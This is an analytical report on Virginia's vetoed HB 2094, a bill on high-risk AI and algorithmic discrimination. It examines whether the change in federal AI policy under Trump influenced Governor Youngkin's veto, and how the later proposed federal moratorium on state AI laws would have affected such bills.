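# Federal AI Deregulation and Virginia's HB 2094

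## What HB 2094 would have required and how it reached the governor

HB 2094 was a Virginia bill to regulate businesses that build or use artificial intelligence to make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. It aimed to prevent discrimination in those decisions. The General Assembly, Virginia's legislature, passed it on 20 February 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March, two months after President Donald Trump took office and turned federal AI policy away from regulation. This report examines whether that federal change caused the veto.

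The timing of the veto suggests that federal deregulation influenced it, but timing is weak evidence. A Republican governor might have vetoed a Democratic bill that put new requirements on businesses, no matter who was president. Judging the federal influence requires knowing what the bill would have done, how much support it had, and how the federal government can affect a state bill.

Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democrat from Northern Virginia, sponsored the bill. She started out as a technology lawyer and business leader at AOL, according to *Michelle Lopes Maldonado*, a profile from SREB, an education board of southern states. She had sponsored a similar bill, HB 747, in 2024. She left the House of Delegates in May 2026, and ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, then hired her as associate director of AI policy.

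In an early 2025 Q&A with Pluribus News, Maldonado explained why she wanted a state law. She said hiring software had already removed women and people of color from the candidate lists that personnel staff see. She wanted businesses to check for such results before releasing a product, and cited social media as a case where lawmakers had waited too long. When the interviewer suggested that existing discrimination law could deal with the harm afterwards, she answered that Virginia needed both. She agreed that she was legislating largely because Congress was not, and said the federal government should have been leading on AI because it is a national issue. She did not argue that states regulate AI better than Congress would, so an opponent could agree that the federal government should lead and conclude that Virginia should wait.

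### Which systems and businesses the bill covered

The final text of HB 2094, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), would have placed duties on developers and deployers. A developer was a business that made or substantially modified a high-risk AI system and supplied it to others in Virginia. A deployer was a business that used such a system to make a consequential decision there. The bill did not cover government bodies. MultiState's *Virginia Moves Legislative Framework for High-Risk AI Systems* (2025) explained that Senator Lashrecse Aird had a separate bill for them.

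The bill defined a consequential decision as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a person gets release from prison or court supervision, education, access to employment, a financial or lending service, health care, housing, insurance, a marital status, or a legal service.

The definition of a high-risk system was the main limit on the bill's scope. The system had to be "specifically intended to autonomously make, or be a substantial factor in making," a consequential decision. The bill tied "substantial factor" to a further term, "principal basis," which meant using the system's output without human review or without meaningful consideration by a human. A system was therefore not high-risk if it only advised a person who then gave its output meaningful consideration. The definition also excluded systems for narrow procedural tasks, systems for preparing an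 assessment that someone else would make, and nineteen listed technologies, from calculators and spreadsheets to chatbots that give information or recommendations under a policy against discriminatory content.

These requirements were aimed at algorithmic discrimination, which the bill defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact on a protected group resulting from the use of an AI system. The word "unlawful" limited the bill to differences in treatment that the law already forbids.

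### Duties, exemptions and penalties

HB 2094 would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. If a business met the bill's specific requirements, a court would have presumed that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

The bill's specific requirements for developers mostly concerned documentation. A developer would have had to tell deployers the system's intended uses, its known limitations and risks of discrimination, how the developer had tested it, and what it had done to reduce those risks, and to update these disclosures within 90 days of a substantial modification. With some exceptions, consumers would also have had to be able to detect that synthetic images, audio or video from a high-risk system were machine-made.

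The bill would have required more of deployers. They would have needed a risk management policy, and would have had to complete an impact assessment before first using a system and again before using a significant update. The assessment would have described the system's purpose, its input data and outputs, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps taken to address that risk. Deployers would also have had to tell people they were dealing with an AI system and explain in plain language what it measured. Some people who received an adverse decision would have had a right to reasons and an appeal.

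Businesses could have met many of these requirements by following the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, or a comparable international standard. The bill thus used a federal document to define good practice while federal policy was changing.

HB 2094 had many exemptions. It exempted insurers supervised by the state's insurance regulator if existing rules against unfair discrimination applied to them. Banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders counted as compliant if a state or federal regulator already had rules or guidance covering their use of high-risk AI. The bill also exempted telehealth providers, and health care organizations whose systems made recommendations that a clinician had to act on. Systems approved by a federal agency were exempt. Systems acquired by the federal government were too, unless they made decisions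 about jobs or housing. No business had to disclose trade secrets, but a business that relied on an exemption had to prove that it qualified.

Only the attorney general could enforce the bill. Each violation carried a penalty of up to $1,000, or between $1,000 and $10,000 if it was willful, plus legal costs. Before suing, the attorney general had to consider whether the business could fix the problem, and could give it 45 days to do so. A business that found its own violation, fixed it within 45 days and reported it had a defense if it was otherwise in compliance. The duties were to start on 1 July 2026.

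### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a vendor sells software for screening job applicants and a Virginia employer uses it. Under HB 2094, the vendor would have been the developer and the employer the deployer. Whether either had any duties would have depended first on what the software was for. Software built to reject low scorers by itself would have been a high-risk system, but software built to rank candidates for a recruiter who reads the applications and forms her own view probably would not. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group that testified against the bill, objected to this test. It warned in *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025) that companies could decide for themselves that their use of AI fell outside the definition.

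The applicant also had to be a "consumer," which the bill defined as a Virginia resident acting in an individual or household context and not in a "commercial or employment context." Lawyers disagreed about whether applying for a job counts as acting in an employment context. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor's Signature in Virginia*, read the definition as creating a carve-out for employers using AI. Another firm, Ogletree Deakins, thought that applicants were "ostensibly" covered because the list of consequential decisions included access to employment. The privacy group EPIC, in its *VA letter on HB 2094* (2025), asked lawmakers to delete the exclusion so that the bill would protect workers.

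For applicants, as opposed to existing staff, Ogletree Deakins's reading looks stronger, because the other reading would leave the phrase "access to employment" with almost no effect. The bill also kept employment decisions covered when it exempted systems acquired by the federal government, and it directed courts to read consumers' rights broadly and exemptions narrowly. Still, an employer would have had a reasonable argument for the other reading, and because of the veto, no court had to settle the question.

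Under HB 2094, if the software was high-risk and the applicant was a consumer, the vendor would have had to supply documentation, and the employer would have had to use it to complete an impact assessment before using the software. The employer would also have had to tell the applicant about the system no later than when it used the system to interact with her. If the software scored only the résumé and form she had submitted, the employer would have owed her no explanation or appeal after rejecting her. If it also used other data, such as a profile bought from a data broker, the employer would have had to give her the principal reasons for the rejection, the types and sources of data, a chance to correct errors, and an appeal, with human review where technically reasonable and practicable.

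If she suspected that the software had marked her down for her sex, she could not sue under HB 2094. She could complain to the attorney general, who could demand the employer's impact assessment, but an employer that had completed the required paperwork would start with a presumption that it had used reasonable care. She could still bring a case under ordinary discrimination law, because the bill's last clause preserved every cause of action that existed before July 2026. AGORA's public archive of AI legislation reproduces the clause in *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)* (2025).

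As passed by the Colorado General Assembly (2024), Colorado's law was broader than Virginia's bill because it counted an AI output as a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome, even when a human made the final choice. It also protected any Colorado resident, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*, while Virginia's bill excluded people acting in a commercial or employment context.

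### The votes and the cost

Maldonado filed HB 2094 on 7 January 2025, thirteen days before Trump's inauguration. The Virginia Public Access Project's *HB2094* (2025) records close votes at almost every stage. Two House committees approved the bill by 12 to 10 in late January. The full House passed it by 51 to 47 on 4 February, the deadline for bills to leave the chamber where they began. The Senate amended it and passed it by 21 to 19 on 19 February, and the House accepted the Senate's version the next day by 52 to 46. Only one delegate, N. Baxter Ennis, changed sides, from no on the first House vote to yes on the last, according to FastDemocracy's *High-risk artificial intelligence; definitions, development, deployment, and use, civil penalties* (2025).

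The first of these votes took place in a House subcommittee on 27 January, a week after the inauguration. With no earlier roll calls on HB 2094 for comparison, the votes cannot show whether opposition hardened when federal policy changed.

There are better signs that the bill had trouble of its own. Maldonado told Pluribus News she had heard that industry was raising concerns with the governor, and that she was working through them with the companies. She won some of them over. Andrews reported in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* that representatives of Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia supported the amended version before a Senate committee. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, still opposed it, arguing that it would hurt innovation without doing much for civil rights. EPIC opposed it for nearly the opposite reason.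 Maldonado told the committee that every stakeholder had got something into the bill and had failed to get something else.

The cost of enforcement was a smaller obstacle. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025) estimated it at $425,475 a year, starting in fiscal year 2027, for two assistant attorneys general and one senior paralegal or investigator. The department's *2024 Session Fiscal Impact Statement* (2024) gave a higher estimate for Maldonado's 2024 bill, $559,708 a year for four staff.

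The bill's supporters did not have enough votes to override a veto. An override in Virginia requires two-thirds of the members present in each chamber, or 67 of 100 delegates and 27 of 40 senators when everyone is present. Supporters had 52 delegates and 21 senators, which left them 15 and six votes short, and the House count had changed by only one during the session. The House sustained the veto on 2 April.

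The decision was Youngkin's, so federal influence could stop the bill by swaying him. He had taken no public position on it when it passed.

### How Washington can affect a state bill

Federal influence on a state can take three forms, and they need different kinds of evidence.

A **political signal** is a federal statement or policy change that makes a choice more or less appealing to state politicians without changing what they may legally do. If a president condemns a type of regulation as bad for American industry, a governor of the same party may expect trouble from donors and voters for signing such a bill. A signal's influence is hard to prove, because a governor who acts in line with it may have held the same view all along.

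**Preemption** occurs when valid federal law displaces state law. For instance, Congress has barred states from regulating airline fares, so Virginia could not enforce a cap on the price of flights out of Richmond. The evidence for preemption is a legal text, and courts decide what that text displaces.

A **funding condition** is a rule that a state receives federal money only if it takes or avoids a certain action. For example, Congress withholds part of the highway money of any state that lets people under 21 buy alcohol. A state may still set a lower drinking age and go without that money.

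An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It binds those agencies but not state legislatures, and it cannot by itself cancel a state law. It can affect a state only in the ways described above. A president can use an order to signal what he or she wants, to direct federal lawyers to argue in court that existing federal law preempts a state's, or to direct agencies to attach conditions to grants, as far as Congress has given them the power to do so.

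One of those grant programs is Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to give states money to connect homes and businesses that have poor internet service or none. BEAD is unrelated to hiring software or algorithmic discrimination, but a condition on its funding can still put pressure on a state that wants the money.

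## The change in federal AI policy and the governor's veto

Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 nine weeks after Trump's inauguration. In those weeks the new administration cancelled the main federal AI policy, started work on another, and sent the vice president to Paris to argue against regulating AI. None of this changed what Virginia could enact, so if it contributed to the veto, it did so as a political signal.

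### What changed in Washington

President Joe Biden had set the earlier policy on 30 October 2023 with *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). Its strictest requirement was that companies building the largest AI models tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, this applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, far more than hiring software needs.

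Biden mostly asked for guidance on discrimination, the subject of HB 2094. The Labor Department had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring, and the housing department had to issue guidance on software that screens tenants. Biden encouraged two financial regulators to consider making lenders check their models for bias, and he told the attorney general to coordinate enforcement of existing civil rights laws. None of this imposed a new duty on an ordinary Virginia employer that bought screening software, so the gap that Maldonado wanted to fill existed under Biden too.

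On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it among 78 Biden-era actions, between an order on vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank, and gives no reason specific to AI.

Trump gave his reasons on 23 January in a separate order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas." He gave three White House officials 180 days to write an action plan, and also told them to look for anything agencies had done under Biden's order that might obstruct the new policy. The order gives instructions only to federal officials and does not mention the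 states.

On the day of the veto, the new policy was still mostly a goal and a list of things to remove, because the plan was not due until July. The administration had stopped taking public comments only on 15 March, after receiving more than 8,700, according to American Banker's *Virginia's governor is the latest to veto an AI bill*. The revocation of Biden's order did not cancel the AI Risk Management Framework, the federal document that HB 2094 relied on, which predated the order.

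Vice President JD Vance put the new policy more bluntly on 11 February, at an international AI summit in Paris. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (Roll Call transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He also promised not to "snuff out" start-ups and complained of the legal costs that Europe's privacy law imposes on smaller firms. He was speaking to foreign governments about foreign rules, but the argument applies equally to a state bill, and lobbyists in Virginia were using it within nine days.

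Neither the orders nor the speech could override HB 2094, so Youngkin was still legally free to sign it in March 2025. Congress had passed no law barring states from regulating AI in hiring or lending, and neither order attached conditions to federal funding for states.

### The lobbying for a veto

The change in federal AI policy could influence Youngkin only if he or his staff connected it to HB 2094, and the R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, made that connection for them. On 20 February, the day the General Assembly passed the bill, Adam Thierer and Robert Melvin wrote on the institute's behalf to ask him for a veto, saying the bill ran "counter to the new vision set forth by the Trump administration." They cited the January order, quoted Vance's line about an industry taking off, and copied three of the governor's aides.

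R Street had already made its case against the bill before it added the references to Trump and Vance. On 27 January, in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that the bill copied European regulation, duplicated existing discrimination law and would cost small companies too much. He did not mention the order Trump had signed four days earlier. Parts of R Street's case were weak. Thierer predicted a "highly politicized permitting process," but the bill that passed did not require permits. The February letter warned of frivolous lawsuits, although only the attorney general could have enforced the bill.

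Other opponents did not mention the president. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the country's largest business lobby, wrote to Youngkin on 19 February that lawmakers should rely on existing laws first. It complained that the General Assembly had not worked out how HB 2094 would fit with the Virginia Human Rights Act, and that the bill, unlike the state's consumer privacy law, had no explicit relief for small businesses. It had made much the same case to legislators in January, including the complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

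The Chamber saw a connection with federal policy, but its request for a veto did not depend on Vance or Trump. On the Chamber's website on 3 March, Richards (2025), one of its policy directors, praised Vance's speech and named Virginia among the states heading toward "EU-style" regulation.

On 28 February, ALEC Action (2025), the advocacy arm of a network of conservative state legislators, appealed to Youngkin's own record. It cited his Executive Order 30 of 2024 on AI in state government and his ban on the Chinese AI model DeepSeek on state devices, and asked him to continue what it called his "consistent and principled regulatory approach." It did not mention the president, although a conservative group trying to persuade a Republican governor might be expected to do so.

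Not all the pressure came from the right. Adam Kovacevich, a former Democratic congressional aide, runs the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that calls itself center-left. In an op-ed for Cardinal News on 19 March, he warned that Virginia could go "from an AI hub into a ghost town." He cited federal layoffs rather than Trump's AI policy, arguing that the layoffs had just hit many Virginia families and the state needed its private technology jobs more than ever. In a state with so many federal workers, the layoffs could plausibly have been another way that federal action influenced the debate. Youngkin did not mention them in his veto message, but he did say the bill would harm job creation.

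### Youngkin's reasons

Youngkin gave no hint of his decision during the lobbying. On 19 March his spokesperson said he was still reviewing many of the 900 bills on his desk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025). He vetoed HB 2094 five days later. In his message, the Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto* (2025), he based his argument on Virginia's laws and economy and did not mention Trump, Vance or federal AI policy.

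Youngkin began with Executive Order 30. Ogletree Deakins explained that the order had the state's technology agency set standards for AI in executive agencies and created a task force of executives, former officials and academics. The order affects private companies only when they supply AI to the state. It showed that Youngkin had acted on AI, but it did not help job applicants rejected by a private employer's software.

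Maldonado had another objection to relying on the task force. She told the Virginia Mercury, in remarks that the Washington Examiner repeated, that she wanted requirements "that don't expire depending on who's in office." Biden's AI order had just ended with the change of administration.

Youngkin also wrote that his administration had met its goal of helping to launch 10,000 start-ups and that HB 2094 would undermine this progress. He added that existing laws protect consumers from discrimination and misuse of their data. HB 2094 did cover only discrimination that was already unlawful, but an applicant who does not know that software scored her has little reason to invoke those laws.

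Youngkin's best argument concerned small firms without large legal departments. The law firm Davis Polk noted that the bill had no revenue threshold and no general exemption for small businesses, so a ten-person company using a high-risk system would have had to write a risk management policy much as a large bank would, unless an industry-specific exemption applied. Virginia governors can return a bill with proposed amendments, so Youngkin could have asked for a small-business exemption. He vetoed the bill instead, which suggests that he objected to the whole approach.

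On the day he vetoed HB 2094, Youngkin signed another of Maldonado's AI bills, HB 2124, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025). HB 2124 extended the law on defamation and fraud to AI-generated content. It punished people who misuse AI but did not require businesses to run compliance programs, so signing it was consistent with his stated reasons for vetoing HB 2094.

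One phrase in the veto message resembles the federal language. Youngkin wrote that HB 2094 risked "stifling the AI industry as it is taking off," and Vance had spoken of killing an industry "just as it's taking off." Youngkin's office had received Vance's sentence in a letter from R Street a month before the veto, so someone there may well have borrowed it. But "taking off" is a common way to describe a growing industry. Even if Youngkin's staff borrowed the phrase deliberately, that would show only how they chose to explain the veto, since they could have written the sentence after he had decided on different grounds.

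### Where the cost estimates came from

Youngkin did not estimate the cost of the burden he described, but opponents did, and the two figures in circulation differ by a factor of about ten. The larger came from a February analysis by the Chamber of Progress, which found that complying with HB 2094 could cost Virginia's "AI innovators" $290 million, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Kovacevich repeated the figure in his op-ed without a breakdown and wrote that each update to a model would add to it. He also valued Virginia's AI sector at $1.71 billion, so his estimate is about 17 percent of the sector's value. A figure that large needs an explanation, even if businesses outside the sector would have borne some of the cost.

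After the veto, two law firms published a figure much lower than $290 million. Ogletree Deakins attributed an estimate of "nearly $30 million" to unnamed industry analysts. Jackson Lewis stated the same figure as fact, without a source, in Workplace Privacy Report's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025). The figure appears in the middle of a summary of the veto message, where a reader could easily take it for Youngkin's own. Someone may have dropped a zero from $290 million, or the lower figure may cover only developers' costs, which is how both firms described it.

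Neither figure came from the state government, which estimated only the cost of the attorney general's extra staff. Thierer had complained in January that no state agency had studied what the bill would cost businesses. His criticism of the legislature was fair, but without a state study, the best-known estimate came from a group campaigning against the bill.

### Other states before and after the federal change

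Youngkin never had to decide on a bill like HB 2094 while Biden was president, so there is no earlier decision to compare with his veto to judge whether he would have signed the bill if federal policy had stayed the same. Politicians in other states did make such decisions under Biden.

Texas offers the best evidence that the federal change mattered. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, had sponsored a bill that borrowed from Colorado's law. In March 2025 he abandoned it for one that dealt mainly with the state government's own use of AI, according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025). The new bill still prohibited certain harmful uses, but a MultiState lawyer quoted by CIO Dive pointed out that it would not require anyone to make sure their AI was not discriminating. The new bill also covered discrimination against political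 viewpoints, which is close to the "ideological bias" that Trump had condemned in January.

Capriglione had backed stricter rules, so a long-standing dislike of regulation cannot explain his change of mind. Pressure from business might explain it, and neither publication quoted him citing Trump as the reason. His case is also only loosely comparable to Youngkin's, because Youngkin had never supported a bill like HB 2094.

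Democratic governors had shown similar doubts before Trump returned to office. California's Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that AI rules must "keep pace with the technology itself." Davis Polk cited this line alongside Youngkin's complaint about a rigid framework. But SB 1047, unlike HB 2094, would have made developers of the largest models test them, build in a way to shut them down and pay for the harm they caused. Newsom objected that it took no account of whether a system made critical decisions or operated in a high-risk setting, and HB 2094 was based entirely on those distinctions. His veto shows that a governor could reject a major AI bill without any push from Trump, but it is little evidence of whether he would have rejected Virginia's.

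Colorado is a closer comparison, because its law was the model for HB 2094. According to Steptoe's *Virginia High-Risk AI Bill Vetoed* (2025), Governor Jared Polis, another Democrat, signed that law in May 2024 but expressed reservations. Kovacevich used those reservations to argue for a veto. Youngkin could therefore already draw on doubts about this type of law from a governor of the party that had passed the bill.

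Party politics could explain the veto even if Trump's AI policy had no influence on it. The bill had passed largely along party lines, so Youngkin would have sided against nearly all the Republicans in the legislature if he had signed it.

Much of the coverage still attributed the veto to Trump. American Banker reported that everyone it interviewed thought Youngkin was reacting to Trump's January order. But the interviewee it quoted on the veto, Michele Alt of the consulting firm Klaros Group, said only that it "aligns with" the administration's approach. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Bill* used the same words, and Davis Polk wrote that Youngkin's reasoning "mirrored aspects" of Trump's order. Youngkin and Trump were both Republicans who disliked regulation, so they would have agreed whether or not one had influenced the other. Neither American Banker nor Davis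 Polk cited anyone in Youngkin's office.

The federal change probably made the veto easier to defend, and the governor may have borrowed a phrase from it. But there is no good evidence that he would have signed the bill without the federal change.

### Maldonado and the consumer groups

Maldonado seems to have expected the veto. The week before, she told the public radio program 1A that she was prepared to reintroduce the bill the next year. She had also signaled that she would keep discussing improvements before the law took effect in 2026 if Youngkin signed it. According to Pluribus News, she said after the veto that she was disappointed and that her bill would have ensured that no one could use AI to discriminate in areas such as housing and health care.

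HB 2094 required only that businesses take reasonable care, and some consumer groups wanted more. On 16 February, EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America asked senators for an outright ban on discriminatory tools, a right for people to sue, and an end to the presumption of reasonable care. They also objected to an exception that let a company refuse an appeal if it thought an appeal was not in the person's "best interest." They urged senators to vote no unless these changes were made.

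EPIC had asked for the veto, though its motive was the opposite of the governor's. Its law fellow Kara Williams wrote in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that the group was "pleased to see it vetoed". Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and lobbies for consumers, told Pluribus News that the bill's shortcomings would have let many companies evade it, and that legislators should aim higher. Both groups wanted a stronger law, but their criticism made the veto politically easier because Youngkin did not face a united consumer movement. The Transparency Coalition, which had supported HB 2094, hoped that legislators would return to the issue.

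### Predictions of more state laws

Some lawyers and advocates thought instead that states would have more reason to protect people from biased AI if the federal government stopped doing so. Alt expected Republican states to follow Trump and Democratic states, led by California and New York, to write new safeguards. Dan Latimore of The Financial Revolutionist told American Banker that Democratic states would probably pass stronger rules if they found the federal ones too weak on discrimination.

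This is compatible with Trump's policy having encouraged vetoes. The same policy can discourage a Republican governor from signing AI bills and encourage a Democratic legislature to pass them, and Virginia had both. Maldonado had already said she was legislating largely because Congress was not.

The volume of bills gives the prediction some support. By late March, state lawmakers were considering about 921 AI bills, compared with 635 in all of 2024, according to MultiState counts that CIO Dive reported. However, many legislators probably planned their bills before Trump took office, and most bills fail. Pluribus News listed sixteen other states with bills on algorithmic discrimination in 2025. The bills in Georgia, Hawaii, Maryland, New Mexico and Vermont had died or appeared dead by the time Youngkin vetoed HB 2094.

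Democrats controlled the legislature in all five of those states except Georgia, so Republican loyalty to Trump cannot explain most of the failures. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, blamed short legislative sessions and budget crises. He told Pluribus News that industry was trying to create the impression of a national turn against regulation, but that he did not believe there was one. Bills he considered strong were still alive in California, Massachusetts and New York.

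## The proposed ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws

On 11 May 2025, seven weeks after Youngkin vetoed HB 2094, Republicans in Congress released a proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Maldonado had said she was ready to reintroduce her bill, but the ban could have prevented Virginia from enforcing any successor to HB 2094 until 2035. The Senate rejected the ban on 1 July.

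The ban, usually called the moratorium, was a short passage in the "One Big Beautiful Bill," which carried most of Trump's tax and spending plans. Bracy, an editor at the privacy association IAPP, found the wording in a memo from Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. IAPP reported that the committee approved the provision 29 to 24 early on 14 May, after Democrats had tried to remove it. The full House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House vote is a poor measure of support for the ban because members were voting mainly on taxes and spending.

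### What the House text would have done to HB 2094

The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces the text that the House passed. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The text defined an automated decision system as any computational process that produces a simplified output, such as a score, "to materially influence or replace human decision making." This definition was wider than HB 2094's definition of a high-risk system, and would have covered software that only ranks applicants for a recruiter to consider.

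The House exempted laws that help companies deploy AI, such as by speeding up permits. It also exempted requirements that come from federal law or from general laws that treat AI like any comparable system. States could also have charged reasonable fees and enforced any provision that carried a criminal penalty.

HB 2094 fitted none of these exceptions. It put requirements on AI specifically, and its penalties were civil.

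| Duty in HB 2094 | Why Virginia could not have enforced it |
|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | It created civil liability for AI systems alone |
| Developers' disclosures to deployers | The House text listed documentation requirements |
| Making synthetic content detectable | The House text listed design requirements |
| Risk management policies and impact assessments | These were documentation, or fell under the words "or other requirement" |
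| Notices, reasons, corrections and appeals | These also fell under "or other requirement" |

The ban would have barred states from enforcing AI laws, but not from passing them. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, noted this in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (Cantwell, 2025), but thought states were unlikely to adopt laws they could not enforce. Her list of laws at risk included Colorado's, the model for HB 2094. If Youngkin had signed HB 2094, its duties would have started in July 2026, and under the ban Virginia could not have enforced them for the first nine years.

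General discrimination law would have remained enforceable because it does not regulate AI. An employer that rejects applicants because they are women breaks the law whether it uses software or a recruiter, so a rejected applicant could still have sued. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who defended the ban, said states could still apply consumer protection laws that did not target AI.

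The bill's text was less clear than Obernolte's assurance. The House joined its conditions for exemption, on helping deployment, on general laws and on fees, with "and," so read literally, a law could have to meet all of them. Discrimination law does not exist to help companies deploy AI, so it would fail the first condition. Virginia would then have had to argue that the ban did not cover discrimination law at all. That is the more natural reading, but a company defending a lawsuit would have had reason to dispute it.

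The ban would have applied to AI rules even if they were part of a general law. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act in 2024 to forbid employers from using AI in discriminatory ways and to require them to tell employees when they use it for employment decisions. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, rated the amendment "likely" to be void under the ban. Haykel worked for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigned against the ban, but the reading follows from the text, because the amendment singles out AI.

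The ban would also have affected Virginia's existing privacy law. Cantwell listed Virginia among the states whose privacy laws let consumers opt out of automated profiling and require companies to assess its risks. She concluded that the ban would have stopped states from enforcing such provisions against AI systems. Youngkin had justified his veto partly by saying that existing laws protected consumers from misuse of their data, but the ban would have suspended some of that protection.

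Daniel Pietragallo, a former Colorado assistant attorney general, told an IAPP conference that a state might get around the ban by suing over the same conduct as an unfair or deceptive practice and leaving automated decision-making out of the complaint. That might have worked against a company that had misled its customers, but it would not have made an employer complete an impact assessment before buying software.

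### The case for one national rule

Supporters of the ban argued that differences among state AI laws are expensive, that a pause would let Congress write one standard, and that competition with China makes delay dangerous.

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that AI does not understand state borders and that the country could not have "a patchwork of 50 states." HB 2094 supports his point because its test for when human review exempts a system differed from Colorado's. An employer hiring in both states would have had to check its software twice. Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator in Maryland, told IAPP that legislators in many states were working together to limit such differences.

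In a joint letter of 14 May, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, Hester, Maldonado and seven others also argued that the alternative to a patchwork of state laws was almost no lasting federal law, rather than a coherent one (Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, 2025). There were only executive orders that "come and go with the tides," such as Biden's, which Trump revoked in January.

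The argument about cost is strongest for small companies, which have fewer sales to spread their legal bills over. Obernolte said the ban was meant to help them and not Big Tech. Haykel, who opposed it, agreed that uniform rules would spare start-ups high compliance costs. Gonzalez and colleagues replied that the costs were trivial for trillion-dollar companies, and complained that Thierer and Kevin Frazier, who had made the case for preemption in the online publication Lawfare, had not tried to estimate them. That criticism of Thierer and Frazier is fair, but it does not answer Obernolte's point about small companies. Alvarez (2025) came closer to answering it in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Alvarez accepted that small firms' worries might have some basis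 but argued that large firms would gain at least as much from a ban. States could address those worries by exempting small firms, which HB 2094 had not done, and keeping the rules for everyone else.

Obernolte also argued for stopping the states before Congress wrote its own law, because he expected state legislators to obstruct it. He said they felt "a creative ownership" over their privacy laws and had obstructed a federal one. Governor Polis had signed Colorado's law, but his spokesman said he generally supported a moratorium to give Congress time to create "a true 50-state solution."

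But the House text did not require Congress to create a national standard, and the ban would have run for ten years even if Congress did nothing. Alvarez argued that conflict between states often makes Congress act, as when courts disagreed in the 1990s about the liability of online platforms and Congress settled the matter with a law known as Section 230. On that view, a ban would have removed the pressure for the national standard its supporters said they wanted. The history of privacy law does not settle the disagreement, because Obernolte blamed the states for the lack of a federal privacy law, while Alvarez blamed companies that had opposed federal bills.

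Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House committee, said the ban would guard against state laws that "can jeopardize our technological leadership." Gonzalez and colleagues answered that China had more national AI regulation than the United States and had caught up anyway. Guthrie's argument applies better to laws on the most advanced models, such as the California bill Newsom vetoed, than to HB 2094, because a Virginia employer's paperwork for a résumé screener would have had little effect on U.S. competition with China.

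### Maldonado and other state officials

Maldonado's joint letter was written by eight state lawmakers from seven states and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of the AI industry. A much larger group, including Maldonado, wrote to Congress on 3 June. The Transparency Coalition's *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* counted 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent among the 260 signers. The signers welcomed Congress's interest in AI but objected to barring all state laws until Congress acted.

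The same day, she appeared on a panel in Washington with two Republicans, Giovanni Capriglione of Texas and state senator Kirk Cullimore of Utah. *Congress faces opposition from US state lawmakers to moratorium on AI laws* (Whitford, 2025) reports that she called the ban a "dangerous path." Capriglione had already abandoned his own stricter bill, but he called the ban "just too big of a hammer to wield" and said it could block Texas laws on deepfakes and on AI in health care. Cullimore predicted that judges would disagree about which state laws the ban covered, leaving businesses more confused.

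Before the veto, Maldonado had presented her bill largely as a response to inaction in Congress, but in June she defended a permanent role for the states. Bloomberg Law's *Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers Oppose Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) quoted her as saying that states would always need to care about some matters that interested the federal government less. She still wanted to work with Washington, and said it was time for federal lawmakers "to join us, not to exclude us." The ban also gave her Republican allies that HB 2094 had lacked, because legislators who disliked her bill could still want to keep the power to write their own.

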